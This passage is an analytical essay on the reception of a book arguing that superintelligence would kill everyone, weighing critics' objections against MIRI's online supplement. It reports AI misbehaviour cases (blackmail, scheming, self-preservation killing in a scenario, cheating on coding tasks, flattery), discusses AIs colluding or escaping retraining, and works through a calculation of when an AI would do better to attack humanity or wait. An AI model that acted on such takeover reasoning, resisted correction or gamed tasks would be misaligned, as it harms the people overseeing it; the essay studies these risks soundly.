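If almost nobody reads books, adding pages to one achieves little. But a book can reach people who never read it, because bookshops display it, newspapers review it and broadcasters invite its authors. Before publication, a MIRI employee said that MIRI had expected a much smaller audience if it self-published the book. MIRI says that millions of people have since viewed interviews and appearances by Yudkowsky and Soares. Most of them have probably never opened the book, so its length doesn't directly affect them.

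### The missing figures

MIRI doesn't seem to have published figures for copies sold, visits to the supplement or scans of the codes. MIRI (2026) does report that the *New Yorker*, the *Guardian* and the audiobook seller Audible included the book in their best-of-2025 lists. Audible's choice suggests that the audiobook found an audience, and McKee thought audiobook listeners were the least likely to visit the website.

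Bestseller lists give only a rough idea of sales. The book placed seventh on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book list and eighth on its hardback list. A commenter on the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* noticed how few Amazon reviews the book had and asked what the ranking really meant. Before publication, Soares had relayed his publishers' estimate that 10,000 pre-orders would give the book a good chance of making the list and that 20,000 would be a big deal. McKee thought that people already worried about AI could account for 6,000 to 8,000 copies, partly by paying for book groups. The MIRI staff member guessed that making the list would take a few thousand more sales outside that community. Early sales may therefore have been around 10,000, but this figure is itself a guess based on these estimates.

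Sales wouldn't show how many people read the book. When someone suggested sending a copy to every office in Congress, a commenter familiar with Washington replied that this is common and that many such books end up in charity shops. The commenter owned one by a Microsoft executive, with the letter to the member of Congress still inside.

There is also no reliable general figure for how many people finish a nonfiction book. E-book sellers can see how far their customers get, but no such figures for this book seem to be public. One rough substitute is how far into an e-book people keep highlighting passages, though many people finish without highlighting anything. There don't seem to be good public figures on how often readers scan codes printed in books, either.

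MIRI could probably produce some of these figures. If each code leads to its own chapter's page, a steep fall in scans between chapter 1 and chapter 13 would suggest that people were giving up on either the book or the codes. A person at MIRI has mentioned monitoring sales, readership and use in universities. In late 2025, MIRI was also planning to hire someone to measure which kinds of communication and argument work. MIRI has shared figures in other cases. Its June 2026 newsletter reports that *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk that MIRI did not make, sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days.

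Without such data, reviewers have had to guess how readers unlike themselves would respond. Shlegeris instead assesses whether the arguments deserve to persuade laypeople, saying in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that he isn't very good at predicting their response. McKee's own book doesn't settle the question either. The MIRI staff member said it hadn't worked, but allowed that this might have nothing to do with its quality. McKee blames his lack of a well-known name, a large following and institutional support, any of which could matter more than a few extra hours of audio.

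The commenter who offered the numbers wished that MIRI could give readers different versions of the e-book and compare the results. McKee thought this would be nice but impossible. It would be hard with a hardback, but not with an electronic text. MIRI could give randomly chosen readers either the short version or one with 12,000 more words. It could ask them about superintelligence before and after, as someone has already done with the audience of a talk Soares gave at Harvard. Comparing the two groups' answers would measure how much the extra words convince people. A bookseller could find out how many readers the extra words drive away by showing shoppers different page counts and seeing who buys.

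MIRI would need about 1,100 people in each group to read their version and answer the questions. That would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of readers convinced, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. For the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and Soares gave away 1,000 e-books, less than half as many as the trial would need.

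## Does the printed argument stand without the website?

The printed book gives good reasons to think a superintelligence built in the next few years would be extremely dangerous. It doesn't show that everyone would almost certainly die, and the website supplies only part of the missing argument. MIRI says the book covers the entire core argument. Objections from well-informed readers are a good test of this claim, because they accept much of the argument and know exactly which steps they doubt. The table shows how four of their objections fare.

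| Objection | Answer in the book | Answer in the supplement | How well it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world may change a lot before superintelligence arrives | Indirect, in chapters 10 and 11 | A short answer on gradual progress | Partly: it assumes that alignment research will still be immature |
| AI training resembles breeding more than natural selection | Implicit, according to MIRI | None that a commenter could find for chapter 4, though an answer for chapter 5 helps | It gives reason to doubt that training works, but not to be sure that it fails |
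| "Only one try" assumes a sudden jump in ability | A case for one try in chapter 10, but very little on fast progress | MIRI's view that speed doesn't matter | Well enough to show great danger, but not near-certain death |
| An AI might have no long-term goals, and governments could wait for clearer warnings | Chapter 3 on goals, less on waiting | Answers on both | Fairly well |

### A changed world

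In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris complains that Yudkowsky and Soares alternate between two claims. They often write that a superintelligence built with techniques like today's would kill everyone, and he has a good deal of sympathy for that. But they also state or imply the title's claim without that condition. This stronger claim needs another premise, which could be that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like the present one. When he worked with them, Shlegeris thought this was their view, and he used to argue the same way. He now thinks they mean that the world may change a great deal but that the changes won't save us, and he says the book hardly mentions this.

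A lot could change before anyone builds superintelligence. It might be decades away, or people might live with fairly powerful AIs for years first and get used to seeing them misbehave. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* even suggests that people could trust the first human-level AIs to do the rest of the alignment work. It cites research in which models that learned to follow instructions on a narrow task, such as answering questions in English, also followed them in programming and in other languages. Good behaviour can therefore spread beyond the training examples. But the new tasks gave the models no new power to misuse, so the research didn't test whether they would still behave well if they had it.

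Invented numbers can show how much the missing premise matters. Suppose a reader puts the chance of extinction at 95% if superintelligence arrives in a world like today's, and at 50% if it arrives after years of experience with strong AIs. If the reader thinks the second case is 70% likely, the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 64%. That is an appalling risk, but it is well short of the certainty in "everyone dies", even though the reader accepts all the book's claims about today's techniques.

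One commenter defended the omission, arguing that the book could skip a rescue plan that looks crazy at first sight. The commenter had never heard a realistic story in which things go well unless people agree to hold off building superintelligence for quite a while. That is a fair reason to leave out a particular plan, but not to leave out the premise, since readers need to know that the prediction also covers a world with much stronger AIs than the ones they use.

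*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* is the closest the supplement comes to an answer. MIRI grants that developers might have plenty of time to try out ideas on weak AIs, but argues that an AI weak enough to study safely will differ in many important ways from the first one strong enough to be a point of no return. MIRI thinks that dealing with all these differences far enough in advance would be very hard even in a mature field, and that hoping to do so in a field still at the stage of alchemy is "wildly unrealistic".

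This answer gives researchers more time but assumes they'll know about as little at the end of it. Shlegeris argues that they might know much more, partly because they'd have stronger AIs to study. MIRI could reply that sciences take decades to mature and the companies won't wait that long. That seems plausible, but MIRI also says on the same page that its concerns don't depend on whether progress is fast or slow, though they do depend on how fast AI improves compared with alignment research.

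Lack of space can't fully explain the gap, because the same gap appears in *The Problem*, an article MIRI published free online. A critic pointed out in the comments that AIs of roughly human ability might exist for several years before much stronger ones. The person who replied agreed that this was a particularly bad place to exaggerate, since it is where MIRI disagrees with its closest allies. The exchange left that person more inclined to rewrite the article.

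Shlegeris also has doubts about the qualified claim. He thinks the reasons to expect an AI to conspire against us are much stronger for a vastly superhuman AI than for a barely superhuman one. But he thinks the weaker AI might kill more people if it took over, because it might have to kill us to get our resources, while a far stronger one could take them without killing us.

### Breeding and natural selection

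Chapter 4 relies on the comparison between training and evolution, which produced people who use contraception. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected to this comparison in 2022. He argued that training is more like animal breeding, because AI developers choose what to reward, while natural selection has no plan. He thought people bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding programme carefully at every stage, he thought it might keep working until far beyond present human abilities.

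Yudkowsky called Christiano's post a solid contribution overall. After the book came out, a LessWrong commenter looked for MIRI's answer to the selective-breeding objection and didn't find one in *Resources for Chapter 4*, so the comparison rests on the book alone.

Duncan Sabien, a fairly senior member of MIRI's staff who isn't a technical researcher, replied with an analogy to tigers. He stressed that it was his own and that, as far as he remembered, neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen it. Tigers can hide in green undergrowth despite being bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see, but it didn't constrain differences in colour that deer can't detect. Sabien expects AIs to respond similarly to the pressures that researchers know how to apply, and to go astray in ways that the researchers can't detect.

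He thinks AI developers are worse off than dog breeders. A breeder starts with an animal whose main traits are well known and can change it only so much in each generation, yet may still end up with a pug that struggles to breathe. To explain the developers' problem to beginners, he draws their tests as a few lines on a page. The developers hope to grow a simple shape that fits the lines, but a great many strange shapes fit them equally well.

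Another commenter pointed out that the tiger's camouflage works, which makes it an example of selection succeeding. By the same logic, developers would get the behaviour they select for, along with some oddities that might not matter. For example, chatbots have apparently led people to use "delve" more often, which nobody intended but does little harm. Sabien's argument therefore needs a reason to think that the unchecked traits would be deadly.

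The commenter who raised the selective-breeding objection also objected to the drawing, because it suggests that training could land on any of the shapes, when gradient descent strongly favours simple ones. To see why, suppose a toy network has 20 on-off switches. A simple rule that fits the data fixes 5 of them and leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce that rule. A complicated rule fixes 15 and leaves 5 free, so only 2⁵ = 32 settings produce it. Even if 100 complicated rules and only one simple rule fit the data, a randomly chosen setting that fits will follow the simple rule about 91% of the time. Gradient descent doesn't choose settings at random, but it finds a large region of good settings more easily than a small one.

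So the number of strange shapes proves very little, and MIRI has to show that the simplest aim that fits the training is bad. The commenter also cited evidence that training is more regular than people might once have guessed. Draxler and colleagues found in 2018 that a continuous path of good settings can connect the results of separate training runs. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on different data can learn such similar internal representations that one model can use another's without extra training. Both findings bear on chapter 4 of the printed text, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results.

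A second MIRI employee replied that a simple aim isn't necessarily safe. If nobody knows how to choose the right data, the simplest aim that fits it could still look very strange to us. The commenter largely agreed and also finds superintelligence terrifying. Image classifiers, for example, often rely on patterns that predict the right label but that people don't notice. But the commenter objected that this is a different danger from the one in the drawing and calls for different safety work and possibly different treaty rules. Sabien became slightly less confident in his explanation and said he would separate the two problems more clearly in future.

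MIRI's supplement already has a better answer under chapter 5, in the example of the chatbot that cares about grateful messages instead of people. That aim fits the training and is arguably simpler than the one the chatbot's makers intended, so the point about simplicity doesn't undermine the example. The example also shows why an unchecked difference between the two aims could be deadly once an AI has real power. But a reader with doubts about breeding would have no particular reason to look under chapter 5.

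It still doesn't refute Christiano, and a later post, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, makes his case in more detail. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of a stress hormone, and they respond more strongly to human faces. Training also has advantages over breeding. It adjusts every weight instead of waiting for a useful mutation, and a language model can represent an idea such as "what my developers want", which a dog's genes can't. The post admits that understanding an aim isn't the same as having it, and that training on one behaviour sometimes changes a model's whole character unexpectedly. Even a superintelligent dog might be bad for us, because it might replace us with better owners.

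The comparison with natural selection shows that an optimising process can produce minds whose aims differ from what it selected for, but it can't show how often this happens when people run the process, watch the results and change the rewards. Chapter 4 gives good reason to worry about an AI's aims, but the example of selective breeding is a serious reason to be less sure that they'd be bad.

### One try, or many?

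In her Asterisk review, Clara Collier complains about premises that the book doesn't fully explain. The most important is fast takeoff, a rapid rise from below human ability to far above it. She found two sentences about it in the introduction and no defence of it anywhere. If AI improves gradually, she argues, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right, because they can learn from AIs only a little weaker than the dangerous ones.

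Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument doesn't need fast takeoff. In the story of Sable, Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately put off any explosive self-improvement until after the AI has won. Harms compares the problem to deflecting a newly discovered asteroid. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, but they have only one real chance because a miss kills everyone. Practice on weaker AIs is similarly useful, but people would still have only one chance with the dangerous one.

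Collier admitted that she had described MIRI's view of takeoff too strongly. But she pointed out that Harms concludes there is only one chance by defining the relevant AI as one that can take over the world. Whether an AI can do that depends on what it is up against as well as how clever it is. For example, biologists have told her that the kind of engineering in takeover stories would take many slow laboratory experiments. There may be a wide range of AIs that outdo human experts but couldn't defeat humanity, and much would depend on what people did while AIs were in that range.

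They also disagreed about Sable. Collier read the story as a sudden awakening, because the AI thinks for sixteen hours one night and comes up with a plan to escape. A defender replied that earlier AIs in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that the engineers had built Sable to think in raw numbers. Collier then cited page 123, where Sable's thoughts drift into something like a new language. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the story to show that the danger doesn't require a leap, but at least one careful reader saw a leap in it.

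Another commenter questioned whether there will be a single dangerous AI. The commenter argued that genetic engineering might one day produce people who are better than us at everything, but that they'd probably take over companies and governments gradually, with no single moment that decided the outcome. The obvious reply is that people can also lose control slowly, and might pass the point of no return without noticing. In the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, which makes a complaint similar to Collier's, a defender says the important gap is between failures people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Gradual progress doesn't remove that gap. Someone then asked where the defender had made this argument in depth. The supplement has a long discussion called "A Closer Look at Before and After", and MIRI refers readers to it for this objection.

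The disagreement is about how much people can learn from one AI about the next. Suppose companies build twenty AIs in a row that could each take over, and the first has a 10% chance of doing so. If people learn nothing, the chance of surviving all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they learn enough from each AI they survive to halve the risk from the next, the chance is about 81%. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee safety, as the 12% shows, and Harms is right that the danger doesn't depend on a sudden jump. But death is nearly certain only if people learn almost nothing useful from each AI, and a sudden jump would be the most obvious reason for that.

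Many researchers now expect the lessons to be useful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the belief that alignment must be right the first time "has been waning". Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks companies can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. The researcher Garriga-Alonso argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage, because it will need so much capital and progress has been so smooth. These are reasons to doubt a sudden jump, though AI could still progress smoothly past the point where people can correct it.

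In a comment on Harms's post, someone who appears to be Harms himself agreed that the book gives no argument that death is certain, and hoped it would persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous. The commenter also rejected the defence that Yudkowsky and Soares only make a claim about today's techniques. He wrote that what matters is whether people will be good enough at alignment when they build a superintelligence, and that nobody can know exactly how good they'll be. This position comes close to accepting both Shlegeris's objection and Collier's.

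### Piper's two hidden premises

Kelsey Piper agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say, and has argued with Yudkowsky about the other half for years. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she credits them with arguing at length that a superintelligence could destroy us, that it would almost surely have goals whose pursuit would destroy us as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. But she thinks their case also depends on two premises that the book barely defends: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs.

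Piper is a little unfair about goals, since chapter 3 argues that training favours goal-seeking. Still, an AI that works hard until it has answered a question doesn't necessarily want anything after that. MIRI has extended discussions online that bear on this, such as "It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness". Piper says in a footnote that when she found a step missing from the book, it was usually on the website.

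Her own review gives another reason to expect AIs with goals. Companies want AI employees that can act independently, and even a chatbot may have to plan and carry out some research to answer a question. So somebody will probably build AIs that pursue long-term goals, whether or not a safer kind is possible. That is enough to support the prediction in the book's title, but not a ban on all work towards superintelligence, because if a harmless question-answerer were possible, governments could allow it and ban the rest.

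Piper illustrates Yudkowsky's view on waiting with an aeroplane. If there is an even chance that it will crash, the airline grounds it first and lets engineers investigate afterwards. Piper thinks governments are unlikely to give up the promised wealth without proof that superintelligence is possible, near and uncontrollable. Waiting for proof would be too dangerous if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but she found the claim that this could happen the weakest part of the book.

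The case against waiting doesn't depend on anything so dramatic. If there is only a 1% chance that waiting another year leads to extinction before anyone sees a clear enough warning, the expected toll is 80 million of the eight billion people alive, and most governments would pay a great deal to avoid that. The supplement's long answer on warning shots also addresses this question. Piper thinks people can find it outrageous that companies are trying to build superintelligence without accepting the whole argument, and she wants democratic governments to stop them.

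### Leaving the qualifications out

None of these critics is a typical reader. A newcomer who has never heard of gradient descent won't stop reading because of an objection about its bias towards simple functions. One defender of the book said that it was for outsiders, and that the exact probability of doom is a favourite topic of people who already follow the subject. The same defender guessed that more than a hundred people with different views had commented on drafts. Shlegeris found most of the printed counterarguments naive, but he had no idea whether they were the right ones for the audience, and he suggested a separate version for people who discuss AI on Twitter.

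Every qualification also takes space and makes the main argument harder to follow. Harms thinks the book is short and clear because Yudkowsky and Soares don't defend the parts of their worldview that aren't central. Another commenter pointed out that different people doubt different steps, so no short summary could satisfy them all. The MIRI employee who defended Sabien's drawing made a political argument, noting that appeals to intuition can sway politicians and the public, while sceptical experts can be very hard to convince after years of debate. The employee also thought that scaring people is worthwhile if they ought to be scared.

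The printed text leaves out many of the qualifications but states its conclusion with the same confidence. One reviewer, who complained that the book doesn't argue for its title, put Yudkowsky's confidence at around 99% and still couldn't explain why it was so much higher than Christiano's. A defender replied that 99% isn't especially high, because evidence that doubles even odds seven times takes them past 99 to 1. The reviewer answered that they held no other belief that firmly when several people like Christiano thought it was probably wrong.

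The defender also explained the confidence by saying that Yudkowsky has examined a great many alignment plans, thinks they all fail, and doesn't accept ignorance as grounds for hope. Someone with a lottery ticket can't claim a 50% chance of winning just because they'll either win or lose. This is a real argument, but it works only if a good outcome is as unlikely in advance as a winning ticket, which the critics dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares could have set it out in a page and let readers judge.

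Another defender thought the critics had misunderstood the book's aim. This defender said the authors claim that everyone would die, but don't claim that readers should be more than 90% sure of it after one book. The defender added that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake. That is sensible advice, but few people who see a flat prediction on the cover will think they are meant to be only moderately worried.

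Stories and comparisons can also take the place of an explanation. Piper offers her own comparison, in which a five-year-old can't trick a parent for long because the child doesn't know which clues give the plan away, such as hands covered in superglue. It works because she only needs it to make the general point that a large gap in planning ability is hard to overcome. Sabien's drawing is riskier because it describes how training works, and a reader who trusts it will get the role of simplicity wrong. The commenter who criticised it worried that people who write for outsiders get better at eloquent allegories and never find time for the account that would convince experts. A treaty would need the support of some of those experts, since politicians will ask them whether the book is right.

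### A disclaimer and four layers

The reviewer who felt the book lacked an argument for its title suggested a change to the introduction. Yudkowsky and Soares could have said there that a short book for a wide audience can't give all their reasons for being almost certain. They could have added that the book had done its job if readers could see why superintelligence might kill everyone, even if they couldn't see why it was bound to, and referred those readers to the website and other writing for the rest. The suggested wording is about 170 words, less than a page. The reviewer also wanted a summary of what had made Yudkowsky and Soares so confident.

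This would have taken little space and answered the complaint about hidden grounds. It would also have weakened the title's claim on one of the first pages, and it doesn't fit MIRI's statement that the book contains the whole core argument. The website also might not satisfy the readers sent there. On gradual progress, for instance, MIRI's best guess is that AI crosses thresholds where its abilities change sharply, but it calls this "ultimately just a guess" and says the argument doesn't depend on it. A more accurate disclaimer would say that the authors' confidence comes from a judgement they formed over decades, and that no single text fully explains it.

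In a December 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky argued that useful intellectual work needs four layers: a thesis, a critique, a response and a counter-response. He reasoned that authors are careful when they expect critics, but critics are careful only when they expect a response, and the people responding need to expect one too. One of his examples was the public argument about evolution, in which biologists explain evolution, religious scholars object that God must have started life, and biologists describe theories of how life could have begun. If the religious scholars never engage with those theories, the debate has no counter-response.

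The book contains the thesis, and each question on the website is a critique followed by MIRI's response. Readers can submit new questions, but MIRI writes the answers, and the pages don't include critics' replies to them. MIRI also words most of the objections, which makes it easier for MIRI to answer a weak version of one without noticing.

Yudkowsky didn't expect every book to contain all four layers. He thought Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had presented to the public the results of a debate that others had already held on mailing lists. By that standard, he and Soares could have left the selective-breeding objection out of chapter 4 if someone had already argued it through. But Christiano raised it in 2022, and the commenter who looked for MIRI's response after the book came out still couldn't find one. Sabien's tigers and the reply about simplicity appeared in a comment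 thread after the book was published.

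## Which critics used the website, and did it change the debate?

At least six critics of the book have argued with specific pages of the online supplement, and one of them, Peter McCluskey, changed his mind on one question after reading it. Other critics mention the supplement without discussing its arguments. When defenders of the book answered critics with links to the site, the critics either didn't reply or replied about something else. Private conversation and new experiments seem to have influenced critics more than the site did.

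### Nine reviews that mention the supplement

The most systematic response is Kraus's Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), which answers five points from the supplement one by one. McCluskey quotes two of the supplement's pages at length and criticises a third in *IABIED* (2025), a post on his Bayesian Investor blog. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), turned to what they call the "online appendix" because they found almost no evidence from real AIs in the book. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, according to its critics, will destroy the world.

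The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog recommends the website over the book for rigorous answers to counterarguments, and he took most of what he discusses from the website. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by someone with a background in social science and national security, quotes the supplement on what an AI would want. The reviewer had several doubts that neither the book nor the supplement settled. A review on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes five passages from the chapter 1 pages.

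| Critic | Outlet | Use of the supplement | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus | Magazine | Argues with it | Help from AIs; gradual progress; public alarm |
| Bayesian Investor | Specialist or forum | Argues with it | Slow progress in safety; AIs' promises |
| Barnett and colleagues | Specialist or forum | Argues with it | Evidence from current AIs; gradual progress |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Specialist or forum | Argues with it | What training produces; warning shots |
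| *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* | Specialist or forum | Argues with it | Whether an AI's wants have limits |
| Effective Altruism Forum review | Specialist or forum | Argues with it | Whether machines will become intelligent |
| Shlegeris | Specialist or forum | Mentions it | Its quality |
| Piper, in The Argument | Magazine | Mentions it | Steps missing from the book |
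| McKee | Specialist or forum | Mentions it | Whether readers will open it |

Six of the nine reviews argue with the supplement, and the other three mention it without quoting it. The table includes only reviews that clearly refer to the supplement, so it shows how critics used the site but not how many ignored it. Most of the reviews are by specialists, with two from magazines and none from newspapers. Counting the reviews that never mention the site wouldn't reliably show how many critics ignored it, because a critic may have read it and seen no reason to cite it, and reviewers with advance copies may have written before the site was live.

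Shlegeris read some of the supplement and thought it somewhat lower in quality than the book, though he wasn't sure how much of this was because the online material goes into more detail. He thinks Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI's staff are very good at making simple conceptual arguments clearly, but weaker when an argument needs attention to detail. He doesn't say which pages he read, so readers can't check his judgement against them. His criticism does fit MIRI's answer on whether an AI would care about us slightly, which starts from a clear idea but then doesn't clearly distinguish a bad future from extinction.

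The Effective Altruism Forum reviewer treats the book and the website as one text, citing page numbers and web addresses side by side, and then complains that "nowhere in the book" do Yudkowsky and Soares explain how machines could become intelligent. The reviewer found MIRI saying online that researchers would probably overcome any remaining obstacles, and reasonably objected that MIRI didn't explain how. The reviewer also wrote that AI only finds correlations and that there was no evidence this could lead to innovation. But a description of how a system works doesn't by itself show what the system can't do.

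One commenter replied that the book is about what happens *if* somebody builds superintelligence, so it doesn't need to explain how. Another pointed out that this defends the title but not the call for a worldwide ban, which makes little sense unless superintelligence is fairly likely to arrive soon.

### Evidence from current AIs

Several critics wanted examples instead of parables. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* complains of "a daisy chain of thought experiments". *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* asks for existing cases of the kind of misalignment the book predicts.

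MIRI has a list of such cases online, and Barnett and colleagues go through it. It has six entries:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began flattering people extravagantly after an update.
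- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

MIRI says these cases seem to come from alien drives that mostly, but not completely, overlap with helpfulness. It contrasts this theory with the companies' view that making AIs nice is easy.

Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

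The critics are right that the list doesn't favour alien drives over human ones. Suppose a reader considers three theories equally likely: that AIs have alien drives, that they have human-like drives, and that making them nice is easy. Suppose also that a list like MIRI's had an 80% chance of appearing under each of the first two theories and a 20% chance under the third. Seeing the list should then raise the probability of each of the first two from 33% to 44% and lower the third to 11%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that MIRI's evidence can count against the companies' optimism without showing that AIs are alien.

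Human-like drives wouldn't necessarily make an AI safe. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a single person who became superintelligent could also be a disaster, because that person would have preferences other people don't share. Barnett and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour making people more intelligent, should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to people. This is a fair challenge, but anyone choosing people to enhance would presumably exclude those who blackmail others.

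The two sides also disagree about what good behaviour proves. MIRI argues online that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues say that by this reasoning you could suspect a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. But nobody trained the coworker to hand out cookies, and we know a great deal about what other people are like. The comparison works better against the claim that friendly behaviour is no evidence at all, which is stronger than what MIRI wrote.

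### Slow progress in safety research

McCluskey quotes MIRI's claim that scientists have made only a little progress in seventy years towards the understanding of intelligence that alignment needs. The claim reminded him of an old estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked a few researchers with twenty years in AI how far their field had come towards human-level ability in that time. They said about 5 to 10% of the way, so at that rate the rest would take another 180 to 380 years. But neural network researchers, who mostly went to a different conference, were just noticing that their own field was speeding up, and they bypassed the work that Hanson's contacts had been measuring.

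On the blog Bayesian Investor, McCluskey doubts that MIRI is measuring the right kind of progress. He thinks researchers may already know most of the basic ideas they need for safety but lack the evidence to tell which ones work. He is about 75% confident that the ideas for safely reaching a moderately superhuman AI already exist.

The history of neural networks is a good reason not to extrapolate from slow progress in one line of research. However, people could tell that neural networks worked from their improved scores on tests that everyone accepted. Alignment researchers have no such test for a superintelligence. McCluskey partly agrees. He thinks the largest obstacle to building a corrigible AI (one that lets people correct it) is observing how corrigible it is.

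McCluskey would replace the comparison to alchemy with a comparison to an army that must not stage a coup. Governments have plenty of tests that suggest soldiers will usually obey, and they understand why soldiers sometimes don't. The hard part is knowing whether the soldiers' training will hold in a situation they have never faced. To help with this, he wants AIs that are superhuman at some kinds of prediction but have little desire to do anything else. People could ask them what results different safety methods would produce.

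Kraus also objects to MIRI's online claim that people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. He finds it hard to rule out that near-future AIs will be capable enough to produce useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone. If he is right, nobody should be nearly certain that the companies' plan will fail. But everyone's life might depend on that plan, and being unable to rule out its success is a weak reason to rely on it.

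### Gradual progress and early warnings

MIRI uses an analogy with dragons to argue that slow AI progress wouldn't save us. If people tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, it wouldn't matter how quickly the dragons grew, because once mature they would band together and roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that people know something about AIs but nothing about raising dragons. They say OpenAI's models became much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

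MIRI's critics dispute the analogy's assumption that the owners learn nothing useful while the dragons grow. Experience with the GPT models doesn't settle the dispute either, because none of them could have overpowered OpenAI if a fix had failed.

Kraus asks why MIRI expects a clean break between AIs that are weak enough to study safely and the first one that could defeat us. He suspects that it is thinking of how human intelligence shot past that of chimpanzees when our brains grew several times larger. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, offers a comparison that doesn't depend on a sudden jump. A ruler thinks his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. But the general will eventually have enough soldiers, and his loyalty until then is weak evidence of what he'll do afterwards.

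This is better than the dragons because it shows how a gradual change can still cross a line, though the general won't know exactly where the line is. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* argues that there should be a wide range in which an AI might win or lose a war against humanity. People often start wars too early, and an AI of roughly human ability could make the same mistake. Commenters replied that an AI can expect to grow stronger, so it has more reason to wait than a human general. Another commenter answered that an AI also has to worry about its successors, which may not share its aims.

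These points fit together in a simple calculation. Suppose an attack now would succeed with probability p. If the AI waits, its chance of success will rise to q, but its makers may replace it first, with probability r. It does better to wait if:

(1 − r) × q > p

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of succeeding if it attacks now and a 90% chance if it attacks later, but a 50% chance of being replaced before then. Waiting gives it a 45% chance of success overall, so it should wait. If the chance of replacement is 80%, waiting gives it only an 18% chance, so it should attack at once. That attack would fail four times out of five, and people would get their warning. Companies replace their models often, which makes an early attack more likely than the story of the patient general suggests. This calculation assumes that the AI doesn't expect its successor to want the same things, and it doesn't show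 whether people would act on the warning.

In its answer on warning shots, MIRI argues that a disaster people could survive would almost necessarily come from a much dumber AI, so people might not respond by restricting superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog quotes this and disagrees. He thinks governments would ban an AI that had just tried to take over, since they abandoned nuclear power after Chernobyl although the risks were very low. He puts the chance of such a ban at about 60% if the earlier safeguards fail. He also complains that MIRI mostly shows that nobody should rely on warnings, which is much weaker than showing that warnings offer almost no hope.

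He is right. MIRI's answer is good advice for a government deciding whether to prepare now, but it does little to support near-certainty. Kraus has a similar complaint about MIRI's remark that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", which he says would take a book of its own to assess. McCluskey estimates a more than 50% chance that a warning would significantly change AI policy, but only about 5% if AI improves as suddenly as MIRI used to expect.

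Kraus's remaining objection is that a superintelligence might face billions of other capable AIs as well as humanity. MIRI replies online that people wouldn't know how to steer those AIs either, so the AIs might cooperate and exclude us. Kraus thinks alignment wouldn't need to be perfect to prevent this. If ten AIs knew about a plot and each had an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if all ten were copies of one model, they might make the same choice, and the chance would be nearer 20%. A mixture of different AIs would therefore be much safer than many identical ones, provided they didn't persuade each other to keep quiet.

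### Wants without limit

According to the supplement, even an AI that could satisfy most of its goals with one nuclear power plant would go on to use the rest of the universe if it had a single preference that more resources could satisfy slightly better. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* quotes this passage and replies with the example of mosquitoes in the reviewer's back yard. The reviewer is far cleverer than the mosquitoes, dislikes them and knows of pesticides that would kill them, but doesn't spray because the butterflies and fireflies would die too. People have many conflicting goals, so they seldom pursue any one of them without limit.

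An AI would take the last of our resources if the gain outweighed the harm to its other goals. MIRI shows that the gain is probably above zero, which is enough only if the harm is smaller than the gain. If the AI didn't care about people or anything that depends on them, taking the resources wouldn't harm its other goals, and MIRI would be right. If it cared about us even slightly, the answer would depend on the size of the gain, which could be tiny for an AI that already had nearly everything else.

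So the objection leads back to whether an AI would care about us at all, which is also the weakest part of MIRI's online answer. One commenter pointed out that the mosquitoes survive only because they are too minor a nuisance to be worth killing. People could survive for the same reason, but they wouldn't be safe.

This reviewer, whose field includes international cooperation, calls the treaty proposal "not particularly fleshed out" and regrets that the book leaves out the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The reviewer doesn't mention the supplement's complete, annotated draft treaty. They may have been judging only the book on this point, or may have quoted one part of the supplement without seeing the part closest to their expertise.

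### Deals with AIs

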